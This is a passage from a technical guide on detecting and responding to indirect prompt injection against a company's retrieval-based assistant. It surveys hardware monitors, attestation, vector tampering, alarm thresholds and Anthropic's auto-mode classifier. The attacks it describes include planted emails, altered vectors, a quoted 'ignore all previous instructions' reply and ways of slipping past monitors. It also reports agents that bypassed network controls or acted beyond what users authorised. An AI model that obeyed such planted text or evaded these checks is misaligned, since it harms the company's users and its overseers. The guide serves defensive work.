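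The list of permitted services does not stop an email that goes through the company's own mail server. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) makes the same point about messaging platforms, whose servers carry messages to both harmless and malicious recipients, and recommends filtering at the application level too. Agents can also exploit flaws in a permitted service. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) cites internal evaluations at OpenAI in which agents bypassed network controls through vulnerabilities in a software package server they were permitted to reach.

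More specific rules can limit what an assistant does with a permitted service. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, checks each request inside the encrypted connection, so its rules can depend on the path requested and on whether the request reads or sends data. Such a rule could allow a company's Teams site but block the address that forwarded EchoLeak's stolen data.

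The company should use site names in the rules where it can, because many services share IP addresses or change them. *Caging the Agents* warns that the list needs regular updates as addresses change. In *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), one version of a detector for unauthorised agents missed every agent whose provider used a shared content-delivery network, which delivers traffic for many companies from the same machines.

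A new list will probably omit something the assistant needs. The *Avalon-M1* proxy has an audit mode that logs what it would have blocked but lets the traffic through. A company could run its list in this mode for a few weeks and investigate each logged destination before adding it, since an attack during that period would appear in the same log.

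## Hardware measurements and attestation

A sensor outside a computer keeps recording even if an attacker takes over the operating system and disables the monitors inside. Hardware measurements are also useful to companies that host models for other people, because an auditor can collect some of these measurements without reading anyone's prompts.

A monitor normally reads a chip's internal counters through software on the same machine. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that whoever controls that software can forge the readings or replay old ones. Only a separate sensor avoids this problem.

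### Radio receivers beside the machine

A processor draws more current when it works harder, and changes in current give off weak radio signals. Gan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGuard*, used these signals to monitor an agent's *skills*, which are tasks such as querying a database or compressing old logs. A skill usually lasts several seconds and has its own mixture of calculation, memory traffic and waiting. The monitor, also called ClawGuard, works as follows:

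1. Two radio receivers, about 2 cm from the machine, each take 20 million samples per second. One is tuned to follow the processor and the other to follow the memory.
2. Software cuts each recording into overlapping half-second windows, because a malicious action may take up only a small part of a longer task.
3. For each window it calculates 320 features. They describe the energy at different frequencies, the shape of the spectrum, the timing of bursts, and how closely the two signals move together.
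4. It corrects the features for temperature and for differences between recording sessions, and keeps the most informative ones.
5. A random forest (here 500 decision trees that vote) labels each window as background, normal or attack. ClawGuard flags the recording if enough of its windows look like an attack.

The researchers recorded 16 ordinary skills and 22 attack skills on a laptop, producing 12,232 recordings that took up 7.82 terabytes. They reported an AUROC of 0.9945 as the main result, based on 11,800 of the recordings, 1,650 with attacks and 10,150 without. At the chosen threshold, ClawGuard flagged every attack and 1.16% of the normal recordings, or about 118 false alarms. The equipment costs around $1,500, and classifying a recording takes 18 milliseconds once the features are ready.

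### How far the ClawGuard result carries

The first problem is that ClawGuard is meant to work even when an attacker has full control of the machine, but its best result depends partly on something that attacker can change. That result used a receiver at 1.8 GHz, and the classifier relied heavily on that band. Gan and colleagues later found that the signal there came partly from the CPU governor, the software that raises the processor's clock speed when the machine is busy. An attacker with full control can change the governor's settings.

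The researchers then measured which frequencies respond to processor and memory activity when the clock speed is fixed, chose 80 and 800 MHz, and made new recordings. ClawGuard now flagged 90.3% of the attacks, but it also flagged 30% of the background recordings. The new recordings covered attack skills and idle periods but none of the 16 ordinary skills, so this test didn't measure how often normal work would cause an alarm.

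The classifier may also have learned to recognise recording sessions. On the ordinary skills, the features carried about 18 times as much information about the recording session as about the skill. The researchers guarded against this by testing on sessions left out of the training data. But they list the ordinary skills and the attacks as separate datasets, with 8-second recordings of ordinary skills and 20-second recordings of attacks. If the 11,800 recordings combine these datasets, the two classes differ in more than the presence of an attack. A good overall score can also be misleading here, since a simpler classifier was 99.3% accurate but caught none of the 11 attack recordings in its test.

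ClawGuard also can't reliably identify which skill the machine is running. Its macro-F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses for each skill and averages the results, was 0.894 with three skills but only 0.146 with all 16. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing among 16 equally common skills scores about 0.06. ClawGuard could easily distinguish some pairs of skills, such as building a software release and compressing logs, but not others, such as database analysis and video streaming.

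This matters because the full design depends on naming skills. A trusted system, separate from the monitored machine, would hold a list of the steps the agent is supposed to take. ClawGuard would recover the actual steps from the radio signals and raise an alarm if the two sequences differed too much. For the Halden question, the list might contain a search and an answer, and the email in Variant C would be an extra step. Gan and colleagues did not evaluate this comparison at scale. Writing the list in advance would also be hard if the agent decides each step from what it has just read. If the agent updates the list after reading the planted email, the list may include the attacker's step.

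The paper does not show that any of the recorded attacks began with an injected document. It describes injection and poisoned document stores as ways an attacker might get in, but the attack skills reimplement malicious actions from an existing catalogue. In one set of 30 tasks, the agent's planner "is induced" to call a malicious file-deletion skill, and the paper does not explain how. The results are therefore evidence about recognising certain malicious programs while they run. The researchers aligned the windows using marks that software on the laptop made when each action started and ended. In a real deployment, ClawGuard would have to get the timing from the trusted schedule.

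Moving ClawGuard to another machine requires recalibration. On a Raspberry Pi, with only 155 recordings, a classifier for all 22 attack categories did little better than chance, and training on one run and testing on another gave a macro-F1 of zero. Detectors that only flagged unusual signals were near chance even on the main data, which suggests that ClawGuard could miss attacks unlike those in its training set.

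A power sensor has similar limits. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cable of an NVIDIA H200, a processor for large AI models, to find out whether it was training a model, running one or doing something else. They made 930 five-second recordings, and their classifier was right 97% of the time on models absent from its training data. This could help a regulator check whether a data centre is secretly training a model. But the Halden assistant runs a model whether it gives the right account number or the attacker's, so the classifier would put both answers in the same class.

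### Counting GPU threads instead of reading prompts

Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception to the rule that the hardware does the same work whatever the text means. Many of their layers contain a set of small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them, so different prompts give the experts different amounts of work. The graphics processor (GPU) launches more threads, or parallel strands of calculation, for an expert that receives more tokens. *ROUTESCAN* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that the thread counts rose linearly with the number of tokens.

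Suppose a layer has four experts and sends each token to two of them. A 10-token prompt produces 20 assignments, which might be split 9, 6, 4 and 1. RouteScan divides by the total so that long and short prompts are comparable:

$$p_e = \frac{n_e}{\sum_j n_j}$$

Here *n<sub>e</sub>* is the work recorded for expert *e*, and the shares are 0.45, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05. RouteScan also measures how evenly the work is spread. It calculates an effective number of experts,

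$$\exp\Big(-\sum_e p_e \ln p_e\Big)$$

which is about 3.3 in this example and would be 4 if the work were equal. A procedure then selects the features that separate harmful from harmless prompts consistently across several datasets, and a logistic regression turns them into a risk score. All the measurements come from the stage in which the model reads the prompt, before it writes anything.

Lv and colleagues tested four open models on two types of GPU. For each harmful request, they wrote a harmless twin by replacing the dangerous words and keeping the phrasing. They trained RouteScan on some collections of harmful requests and tested it on another, with AUROCs from 0.919 to 0.999. They also tested jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get past the model's safeguards. On two jailbreak methods absent from the training data, the AUROC was at least 0.954 on both models they tried.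 The default threshold transferred less well, with a worst-case accuracy of 85%.

In these tests, a user typed every harmful request, and none of the prompts contained a retrieved document. There is good reason to doubt that the results would carry over to the Halden example. The harmful requests differed from their twins in dangerous vocabulary, whereas an instruction to quote a different bank account uses the same vocabulary as the genuine chunks. The instruction is also a small part of the prompt. If it takes up 50 of 2,500 tokens, it accounts for only 2% of the assignments, though it may affect where the router sends later tokens. These tests therefore don't establish that RouteScan detects injections, which would require testing it on prompts with and without a planted chunk.

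The counts are meant to let an outside auditor check a cloud provider's service for harmful use without seeing the prompts. In a test with synthetic medical notes, an attacker who had the counts could not recover any exact names, dates or conditions. But the counts partly predicted whether a prompt concerned cancer, with an AUROC of 0.746 on scenario types absent from the training data. Gargiulo and Kulp cite other work that reconstructed users' text from expert routing, so the protection probably depends on releasing only totals for a whole prompt.

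RouteScan doesn't protect against a dishonest provider, because the provider collects the thread counts. It also offers little to a company that runs its own assistant. That company already has the prompt and the activations, which contain far more information than the counts.

### Altered computation on a GPU

GPU counters are much better at detecting changes to the computation itself. In *ShadowScope*, Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues (2025) recorded counters, including instructions executed and memory reads and writes, while trusted GPU programs ran normally. They then compared later runs with these recordings.

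A GPU application runs many small programs one after another. ShadowScope inserts a short, recognisable operation before and after each one so that they can be compared separately. A segment matches if its correlation with the reference is above 0.8, and four mismatches in a row raise an alarm. The researchers recorded each application 100 times running normally and 100 times under attack. The table gives averages over four to seven applications, rounded to whole percentages.

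| Attack | What it does | Attacked runs flagged | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | Makes the GPU run the attacker's code | 96% | 9% |
| Skipped layers | Stops parts of a neural network from running | 95% | 2% |
| Rowhammer | Reads memory so rapidly that stored bits may flip | 100% | 4% |
| Slowdown | Blocks memory that other programs need | 100% | 4% |

The false-positive rate reached 25% for one sorting program because its parts finished before the counters could take enough readings. Running other programs on the same GPU also made normal runs match the reference less closely. The neural networks in these tests were image classifiers, so the figures are only a rough guide for a language model, whose prompts and answers vary in length.

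These attacks change which instructions the GPU executes or how it uses memory. A planted email does neither, so ShadowScope would have nothing to detect. ShadowScope could help if an attacker replaced the model's code or corrupted its calculations, provided the counters and the software that reads them remained trustworthy. Almusaddar and colleagues note that operators often disable software access to GPU counters because the counters can leak information about other users' work. They also designed a version that makes the comparison on the chip.

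### Attestation, and why a planted document passes

Attestation is a signed statement, rooted in hardware, of which code a machine is running. Someone without access to the machine can check it. Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of the computer that the hardware isolates from everything else, including the main operating system.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe the process for a public program that receives an input *x* and produces a response *r*:

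1. **Measure.** When the program loads, the trusted environment calculates a hash *m* of its code. A hash is a short fingerprint, and changing even one line of code produces a different one.
2. **Commit.** The program calculates *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), which ties the statement to this input and this response.
3. **Sign.** The platform signs *m* and *d* with a key that the program's owner can't obtain.
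4. **Verify.** The recipient checks the signature with the platform's published certificate, compares *m* with the hash of the expected code, and recalculates *d*.

A recipient can also send a random challenge for the machine to include in the signed statement, so that nobody can reuse an old statement.

Large models need this protection on the GPU as well as on the main processor. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) combines a confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100 GPU that can attest to its own configuration. It produces signed evidence about datasets, training, single answers and whole chat sessions. Common operations took less than 11% longer with it. Its protection depends on trusting the chip makers and does not cover physical attacks on the hardware.

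Suppose the Halden assistant runs in such an environment. The approved program searches the accounts mailbox, puts five chunks in a prompt and returns the model's answer. It follows the same steps when one of those chunks is the planted email. The email is data, so the hash of the code stays the same, the signature is valid, and attestation gives no warning that the answer is wrong. If *x* includes the whole prompt, the statement proves that the approved program received the planted text and produced the wrong account number. This might help an investigator, since nobody could later alter the logged prompt or answer without causing a mismatch.

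Attestation helps when someone has replaced the approved program, for example with a copy that skips the link check or sends every prompt to an outside server, because the replacement has a different hash.

### Proving that a guardrail ran

A company that rents an assistant can't see whether the supplier runs the safety checks it advertises. Jin and colleagues used attestation to provide evidence that the checks ran. They put a public guardrail, which is software that checks an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls, inside a public wrapper program. The hardware measures both before the supplier loads its private agent, which can communicate only through the wrapper. A customer can confirm that the advertised guardrail ran before the response came, without seeing the supplier's prompts or agent.

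The implementation used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with an OpenClaw agent and GPT-5.1. Verification caught a modified guardrail in all 10 attempts, as well as all 100 changes to the signed statement and all 100 changes to the response. Running inside the enclave made responses and guardrail checks 25% to 38% slower, and producing the statement took another tenth of a second. The enclave needed a machine that cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for a small ordinary one.

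The proof's usefulness depends on the guardrail's accuracy, because a customer could receive a valid proof that the guardrail ran even if it missed the planted email. Llama Guard 3, one of the two guardrails in the experiment, caught 54% of the unsafe content in a public dataset, and 41% of its alarms were false. The experiment did not test either guardrail on injection detection.

Jin and colleagues say that this kind of proof does not establish safety. Because the guardrail's code is public, a dishonest supplier or an outside attacker can practise getting text past it. An agent that can run commands inside the enclave might also bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues recommend that the supplier add only prompts and similar material that can't execute. The agent in their experiment also called an outside model, so the proof covers how the program made the call but not what happened on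 the model provider's machines.

An accounts department could reasonably ask for a proof that the injection detector, the link check and the check against the list of permitted recipients all ran. The two checks follow fixed rules, so knowing that they ran is stronger evidence than knowing that the detector ran, since the detector is a classifier and can make mistakes.

### Signed documents with unprotected vectors

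A company may also want to verify that its documents come from an approved source. A publisher can sign a collection of documents, and the recipient's software can reject any later change. But RAG retrieves documents by their vectors, and a valid signature does not show that a vector matches its text.

*Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) examines this gap in small offline devices. These devices often receive vectors along with the text because calculating them is slow. On a Raspberry Pi 5, one model took about 29 minutes to process 950 passages. An attacker inside the publishing process can alter the vectors before the publisher signs the package, leaving the documents unchanged. The search then returns what the attacker chose, even though every document still looks harmless to a reviewer.

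A verifier can check each vector by calculating it again and comparing the two. Correctly computed vectors can differ slightly between machines, so the verifier has to accept a small difference. If it requires a cosine similarity of at least *τ*, for example, an attacker can submit a vector at any angle up to arccos *τ* from the recalculated one and still pass.

Suppose the Halden question is 40° from the contract clause and 45° from some other chunk. The margin is 5°. If the verifier tolerates 8°, an attacker can rotate the other chunk's vector by 8° towards the question, which puts it 37° away and ahead of the contract. For a set of questions *Q* with margins *m(q)*, the share exposed to this attack is

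$$HR(\tau) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \mathbf{1}\big[m(q) < \arccos \tau\big]$$

where the bracketed term counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A company can calculate this from its own documents and past questions without attacking anything. The next table gives the results for 3,301 questions with a small embedding model, counting only questions for which the correct passage originally ranked first.

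| Minimum cosine similarity | Permitted angle | Exposed if the attacker knows the question | Exposed if the attacker knows only similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 16.8% | 2.3% |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 54.7% | 10.2% |
| 0.95 | 18.2° | 91.9% | 30.8% |
| 0.904 | 25.3° | 98.4% | 44.0% |

The last threshold is loose to allow for low-precision arithmetic, which lets the Raspberry Pi run the embedding model faster but changes the vectors considerably. Accepting 99.9% of honestly computed vectors requires a threshold of about 0.904.

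Feretzakis and Papaspyridis then attacked a small language model on the Raspberry Pi. They added an editorial note with an instruction stating that the requested information was not in the collection, and gave it a vector close to each question's. At the 0.904 threshold, the note reached the top three results for 94 of 100 questions. Correct answers fell from 75% to 39%, and refusals rose from 13% to 50%. At 0.999, the note got through for only two questions, and the model answered almost as well as before. An off-topic note needs a much larger rotation than a chunk that already ranks second, so the first table column overstates the danger from this attack.

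This is a damaging indirect prompt injection, but the attacker needs more access than the outsider who emailed Halden's supposed bank details. The attacker has to control the vectors or the system that publishes them.

Large document stores can also be exposed, because many compress their vectors. One common method, product quantisation, divides a vector into pieces and replaces each piece with the number of the closest entry in a codebook. Reconstructing the vector from these numbers can introduce an error of 23° to 40°, and a verifier that tolerates this much error leaves nearly every question exposed. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tried the attack on a store of 57,638 documents built with FAISS, a widely used search library. All 60 altered vectors passed the check, and 15 of them put the attacker's document first.

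The solution is to compare the codebook numbers. The verifier calculates its own vector from the text and compresses it with a trusted codebook. It accepts a different number only where its own value lies so close to a boundary that normal rounding could explain the difference. It then replaces the stored numbers with its own, so the publisher can no longer influence the search. This blocked all 60 altered vectors and, with suitably calibrated boundaries, accepted all the unaltered ones in tests on three platforms. The main drawback is the extra computation. Checking eight passages per second on the Raspberry Pi slowed the language model by 23% to 31%, so it is better to check them when the device is idle.

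The Halden email would pass this check too, because its correct vector is already close to the question.

### Choosing among the techniques

Each technique addresses a different part of the problem and requires the company to trust something different.

| Technique | Problem it addresses | What the company has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| ClawGuard | Malicious programs on a machine whose software is compromised | The receivers, their calibration and a separate record of the intended steps |
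| RouteScan | Harmful requests that an auditor must not read | The provider that collects the thread counts |
| ShadowScope | Altered GPU computation | The counters and the software that reads them |
| Attestation | Replaced or modified code | The chip maker or cloud provider |
| Proof-of-Guardrail | A supplier that skips its advertised checks | As for attestation, and the quality of the guardrail |
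| Vector verification | Vectors that do not match their text | The verifier's own embedding model and codebook |

The outsider in the Halden example controls one email and none of the components in the last column, and no result shows that these techniques would detect the wrong account number in Variant A. The application trace should therefore still come first. But recalculating the stored vectors is worthwhile if several people or programs can write to the vector database, and attestation is worth requesting from a supplier that runs the assistant on its own servers.

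Radio monitoring makes sense only if the company seriously expects an attacker to take over the machine. Even then, a firewall and a log server on separate machines would survive the takeover and be much easier to maintain. They would record the compromised machine's connections, but not what it does locally.

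## Setting the alarm threshold and responding to alarms

The monitor raises an alarm when a suspicion score passes a threshold. Where to set that threshold and how the system should respond to an alarm both depend on how rare attacks are, because even a detector with excellent test results can produce mostly false alarms when nearly everything it checks is harmless.

### How many alarms are real

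Let *b* be the base rate, *t* the true-positive rate and *f* the false-positive rate. Of all the items a monitor checks, a share *bt* are attacks that it flags, and a share (1 − *b*)*f* are harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of alarms that are real:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{bt}{bt + (1-b)f}$$

Suppose a monitor checks one million retrieved chunks, catches 95% of the attacks and flags 1% of the harmless chunks.

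| Base rate | Attacks | Attacks flagged | Harmless chunks flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Every row has about 10,000 false alarms, but the number of real ones falls from 9,500 to 95. In the last row, staff would review about 106 alarms for each attack they found. Catching every attack would raise the precision in that row only from 0.94% to 0.99%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 49%. If a detector catches nearly all attacks, about half its alarms are real when the false-positive rate equals the base rate.

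The precision of ClawGuard, the radio monitor, also depends on how common attacks are. In the test by Gan and colleagues, it flagged every attack and 1.16% of the normal recordings. Attacks made up 14% of the recordings, so about 93% of the alarms were real. If one recording in a thousand were an attack and both rates stayed the same, the formula would give a precision of about 8%.

Estimates of the base rate of attacks are mostly guesswork. Kale and Vishwanath assumed 1% when they estimated the cost of running their probes. They describe that rate as higher than estimates for web pages and close to an estimate for job applicants' CVs. A company can later estimate its own rate by dividing confirmed attacks by items checked, but this leaves out the attacks its monitor missed.

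The false alarm rate also depends on what the monitor counts as an item. The Halden question retrieves five chunks. If each harmless chunk has an independent 1% chance of causing a false alarm, about 4.9% (1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup>) of harmless questions that retrieve five chunks will cause at least one.

### Choosing a threshold

One method is to put a price on each kind of error. If a missed attack costs *c<sub>miss</sub>* and a false alarm costs *c<sub>false</sub>*, the expected cost per item at threshold *τ* is

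$$C(\tau) = b\,c_{miss}\,[1 - t(\tau)] + (1-b)\,c_{false}\,f(\tau)$$

and the company picks the *τ* that makes this smallest. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, did something similar at Google DeepMind for probes that detect users asking for help with cyberattacks. They gave the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate. A company with one attack per thousand items would arrive at the same weighting if it thought a missed attack was about 100 times as costly as a false alarm. An accounts department might put the figure far higher, since a false alarm costs a few minutes and a payment to the wrong account can cost the whole invoice. In that case it should accept more false alarms, up to the number its staff can properly investigate.

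The second method needs no examples of attacks. The company scores a sample of its normal traffic and sets the threshold so that a chosen share, such as 1%, lies above it. In Kale and Vishwanath's estimate, this reduced the number of second checks more than better training data did. At the default threshold of 0.5, the standard probe sent 315,000 of every million tool outputs to a second check, which would take 88 hours at one second each. Their improved probe sent 74,000. With a threshold set on normal traffic from the training applications, each probe sent about 20,000, although the standard probe then missed more of the successful attacks.

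Such a threshold can flag more normal outputs than intended when the traffic changes. On one of the six models, a threshold set to flag 1% of the normal outputs from half of an application's tasks flagged 16% of those from the other half. Kale and Vishwanath also projected that if half of all normal outputs contained a harmless instruction to a human reader, the improved probe's second checks would rise from 21,000 to 73,000 per million. Invoices and supplier emails are full of such instructions, so an accounts department should set the threshold using its own documents.

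Prompt length can also make a threshold unreliable. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones, often close to a million tokens. A probe that averaged its score over all the tokens missed 99% of the attacks, because a short harmful passage hardly changed the average. One that used the highest-scoring tokens missed none but flagged 44% of the harmless prompts, because a longer prompt has more chances of producing a high score. A probe that averaged scores over ten-token windows and used the highest average missed 3% of attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts. The attacks were harmful requests, not injections, but detecting a planted sentence among five long chunks presents the same difficulty.

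### A fast check followed by a slow one

The usual remedy for false alarms is to let a cheap first check flag generously and to send only the flagged items to a slower, more accurate one. If the checks cost *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> per item, and the first has rates *t*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>1</sub>, the average cost per item is

$$c_1 + \big[b\,t_1 + (1-b)f_1\big]\,c_2$$

At a base rate of 0.1%, the monitor from the first table sends 950 attacks and 9,990 harmless chunks to the second check. At one second per chunk, checking them takes about 3 hours, compared with 278 hours for all one million chunks. If the second check confirms 90% of the attacks it receives and 2% of the harmless chunks, 855 real alarms and about 200 false ones remain, so precision rises from 8.7% to 81%. But the two checks together catch only 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of the attacks, so the miss rate rises from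 5% to 14.5%. This happens because the second check can dismiss a real attack and doesn't receive the ones the first check missed.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows the same trade-off. It normally asks the user before running a command, but in auto mode a classifier approves or blocks the action instead. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier's first stage outputs only yes or no, and the second reasons at length about anything the first has flagged. Adding the second stage cut the false-positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by employees. It also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, which are closer to Variant C. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified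 the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it.

### Why miss rates do not simply multiply

A company could instead run two detectors side by side and act on an alarm from either. If each misses 10% of attacks, it is tempting to multiply and expect a combined miss rate of 1%. The correct calculation is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses})$$

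and the last term is usually well above 10%, because an attack that fools one detector tends to be a difficult one.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 attacks are blatant and 100 are subtle. Each of two detectors misses 5% of the blatant attacks and 55% of the subtle ones, or 45 + 55 = 100 in all. Even if their errors are unrelated within each group, both detectors miss 900 × 0.05² + 100 × 0.55² = 32.5 attacks on average, more than three times the 10 expected from multiplying their overall miss rates. In a two-stage check, where an attack escapes if either detector misses it, this overlap reduces the number of attacks that escape.

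| How the two detectors' misses relate | Missed if either alarm is enough | Missed if both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1% | 19% |
| Related through blatant and subtle attacks | 3.25% | 16.75% |
| Exactly the same attacks | 10% | 10% |

How well real detectors work depends heavily on the type of attack. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested the pattern-matching rules in prompt-shield, an open-source detector he develops. The rules caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtle indirect injections. Two sets of such rules would mostly miss the same attacks.

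Detectors that use different information should miss fewer of the same attacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared a probe with separate language models trained as classifiers, using attempts to get around a model's safeguards on weapons. The probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other, and the probe combined with one small classifier stopped more attacks than the two classifiers combined. To measure the overlap for injection, the company should run both detectors on the same attacks and count how many both miss.

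Each added detector also brings its own false alarms. When Munirathinam added one that compares text with known attacks, the number of harmless prompts flagged in one test rose from 3 to 13 out of 339.

### What developers run

Auto mode's second monitor is a probe that Anthropic uses to scan each tool result before the agent reads it. If the result looks like an injection, the probe leaves the text in place but adds a warning to treat it as suspect and keep to the user's request. A false alarm therefore does little harm, but when the alarm is correct, the agent still reads the planted instruction. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for this probe. Kale and Vishwanath cite the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 as evidence that Anthropic uses injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products.

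The classifier that approves actions receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. An injection therefore has to get past the probe and then make the agent propose an action that looks legitimate based on those inputs alone. This should make the probe and the classifier less likely to miss the same attacks, but Anthropic doesn't publish a combined miss rate. Like AgentVisor, the design is also weak at handling account numbers that come from documents.

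Auto mode skips the classifier for read-only tools and for edits to files inside the project. Skipping harmless items raises the base rate of attacks among the rest. If a tenth of the Halden assistant's answers contain an account number, and every Variant A attack is among them, checking only those answers raises the base rate from 0.1% to 1%. This would raise the precision of the monitor in the first table from 8.7% to 49%.

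The other detailed figures concern users who ask for harmful help, not injections. Cunningham and colleagues ran a two-stage system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic for a month without letting it block anything. A linear probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. Since nearly all the traffic was presumably harmless, the false-positive rate can't have been much above 0.05%. The system used about one-fortieth of the computation that a single large classifier would need to check everything. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter model.

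Google's cascade, described by Kramár and colleagues, clears prompts with low probe scores, flags those with high scores, and sends only those in between to a language model. When about 8% of prompts went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weighted error was lower than for the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes now running in Gemini, but these figures come from tests rather than live use.

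### Responses and their deadlines

An alarm can come before the model generates anything, after it has proposed an answer or tool call, or after the effect.

| When the alarm comes | Responses still in time |
|---|---|
| Before generation | Drop the chunk, or keep it with a warning. Withhold tools for this run. |
| After generation, before the answer appears or a tool runs | Generate the answer again without the chunk. Refuse the tool call, ask the user, or stop the run. |
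| After the effect | Quarantine the document, review earlier runs, and warn the people affected. |

The last responses are worth adding to an earlier alarm too, because the same email may already have reached other employees.

The deadline for an alarm depends on when the harm occurs. In Variant C, it is the moment the email tool runs. In Variant B, it can be the moment the answer appears or, if the answer appears word by word, the moment each address appears. Variant A leaves more time because the damage occurs when someone pays the wrong account, perhaps days later. An alarm an hour after the answer can still prevent the payment if the company can tell who received that answer.

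An alarm's delay includes the time needed to collect data as well as the time needed to classify it. ClawGuard classifies a recording in milliseconds, but the recording lasts 8 or 20 seconds, and by then the email in Variant C has probably been sent. A language-model check before each tool call takes one second, longer than ClawGuard's classification, but it finishes before the email is sent.

**Dropping the chunk** does little harm when the system has other sources. A false alarm removes one passage, and four chunks about Halden remain. But if the alarm concerns the whole prompt, the application may not know which chunk to drop and may have to score each chunk separately or use the removal test.

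**Withholding tools** is a suitable response when an alarm is uncertain. The assistant can still answer the question about payment terms, but it can't send an email during that run. This stops Variant C but doesn't prevent a wrong account number or a link from appearing in the answer.

**Stopping the run** is the safest response to a clear attack but a poor one to an uncertain alarm. At auto mode's 0.4% false-positive rate, a task with 100 tool calls would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming false alarms are independent. Auto mode therefore tells the agent why it refused the call and instructs it to look for a safer approach instead of a way around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, it asks the user, or ends the run if nobody is there to ask. A RAG assistant that continues after an alarm should also remove the suspect chunk, or any injected instruction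 will still be in the prompt when the model tries again.

**Asking the user** works only if the user looks carefully. Anthropic found that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests. Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026) reports an Anthropic study in which 1,053 testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, while the auto mode classifier caught 89%. Those were programmers approving commands during long sessions, and an accounts clerk might do better with a rare and specific question, such as "This account number comes from an email received yesterday and differs from the one on Halden's last invoice. Have you confirmed it by phone?"

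**Quarantining the document** means keeping it out of search results while someone investigates and uses the trace to review earlier runs that retrieved it. Blocking a single attempt leaves the attacker free to try again. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on an attack against an agent that operates a graphical interface. By the 200th attempt, the attack had succeeded 57.1% of the time with safeguards and 78.6% without them. A company that notices the first failed attempt can close the route the attacker used, such as automatic indexing of mail from unknown senders.

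### Alarms that an attacker wants

An attacker can exploit automatic removal to hide genuine information from the assistant. Suppose the document store keeps each email thread as a single document, and one thread contains Halden's genuine bank details. A fraudster adds a reply to that thread with a crude instruction to ignore all previous instructions. The monitor correctly flags the thread, and the system quarantines it. The fraudster has also sent a notice that gives a false account number but contains no instruction, so the injection detector does not flag it. If no other document contains Halden's account number, the assistant now has only the fraudster's.

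A more accurate detector wouldn't prevent this, because the thread does contain an injection. The mistake is removing too much. The system should drop the reply and keep the older messages, or revert to the last version of the document before the suspicious change.

An attacker can also set off alarms with text that contains no attack. The training data for Kale and Vishwanath's improved probe included no harmless examples of two attack formats, including lines that begin with "TODO:". In familiar applications at the default threshold, the probe flagged 49% of harmless notices in those formats. Large numbers of such documents could fill the queue for the second check. At one second each, 50,000 of them would take almost 14 hours, and the company has to decide in advance whether unchecked documents wait or go through. Limiting how many checks one source can use and giving established suppliers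 a separate queue would reduce the damage.

Rules that penalize a source carry a similar risk. Prompt-shield records near misses and becomes stricter with a source that produces many. In Munirathinam's test, ten inputs that scored just below the threshold caused it to block a later, lower-scoring one from the same source. This helps against an attacker who is trying to find the threshold. But if the source is identified only by an email address, someone who forges Halden's address could get Halden's real invoices blocked.

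An alarm from a classifier should therefore lead only to a temporary quarantine, which a person confirms or lifts. The monitor should raise a separate alarm when quarantine removes most of the documents about one supplier, or the only document that gives an account number. In that case, the assistant should tell the employee that it has withheld a source and give no account number until someone has checked with Halden.

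## Testing a monitor before relying on it

A company needs to know its monitor's error rates before it can choose a threshold or decide which alarms should block an answer. Published rates depend heavily on the documents, attacks and model used, so the company should test the monitor on its own assistant, in roughly the order below.

### Define the harm

The tester first defines which outcomes count as a successful attack, precisely enough for software to check. For the Halden assistant, these could be an answer that gives any account number other than Halden's (Variant A), an answer with a link or image address that carries the discount (Variant B), and an email that sends contract terms to an unapproved recipient (Variant C).

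*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) counted an attack as successful only if Gemini made a working tool call that passed the user's private data to the attacker. Writing out the call as text did not count, because that would not have sent anything.

### Collect ordinary documents, including ones that give instructions

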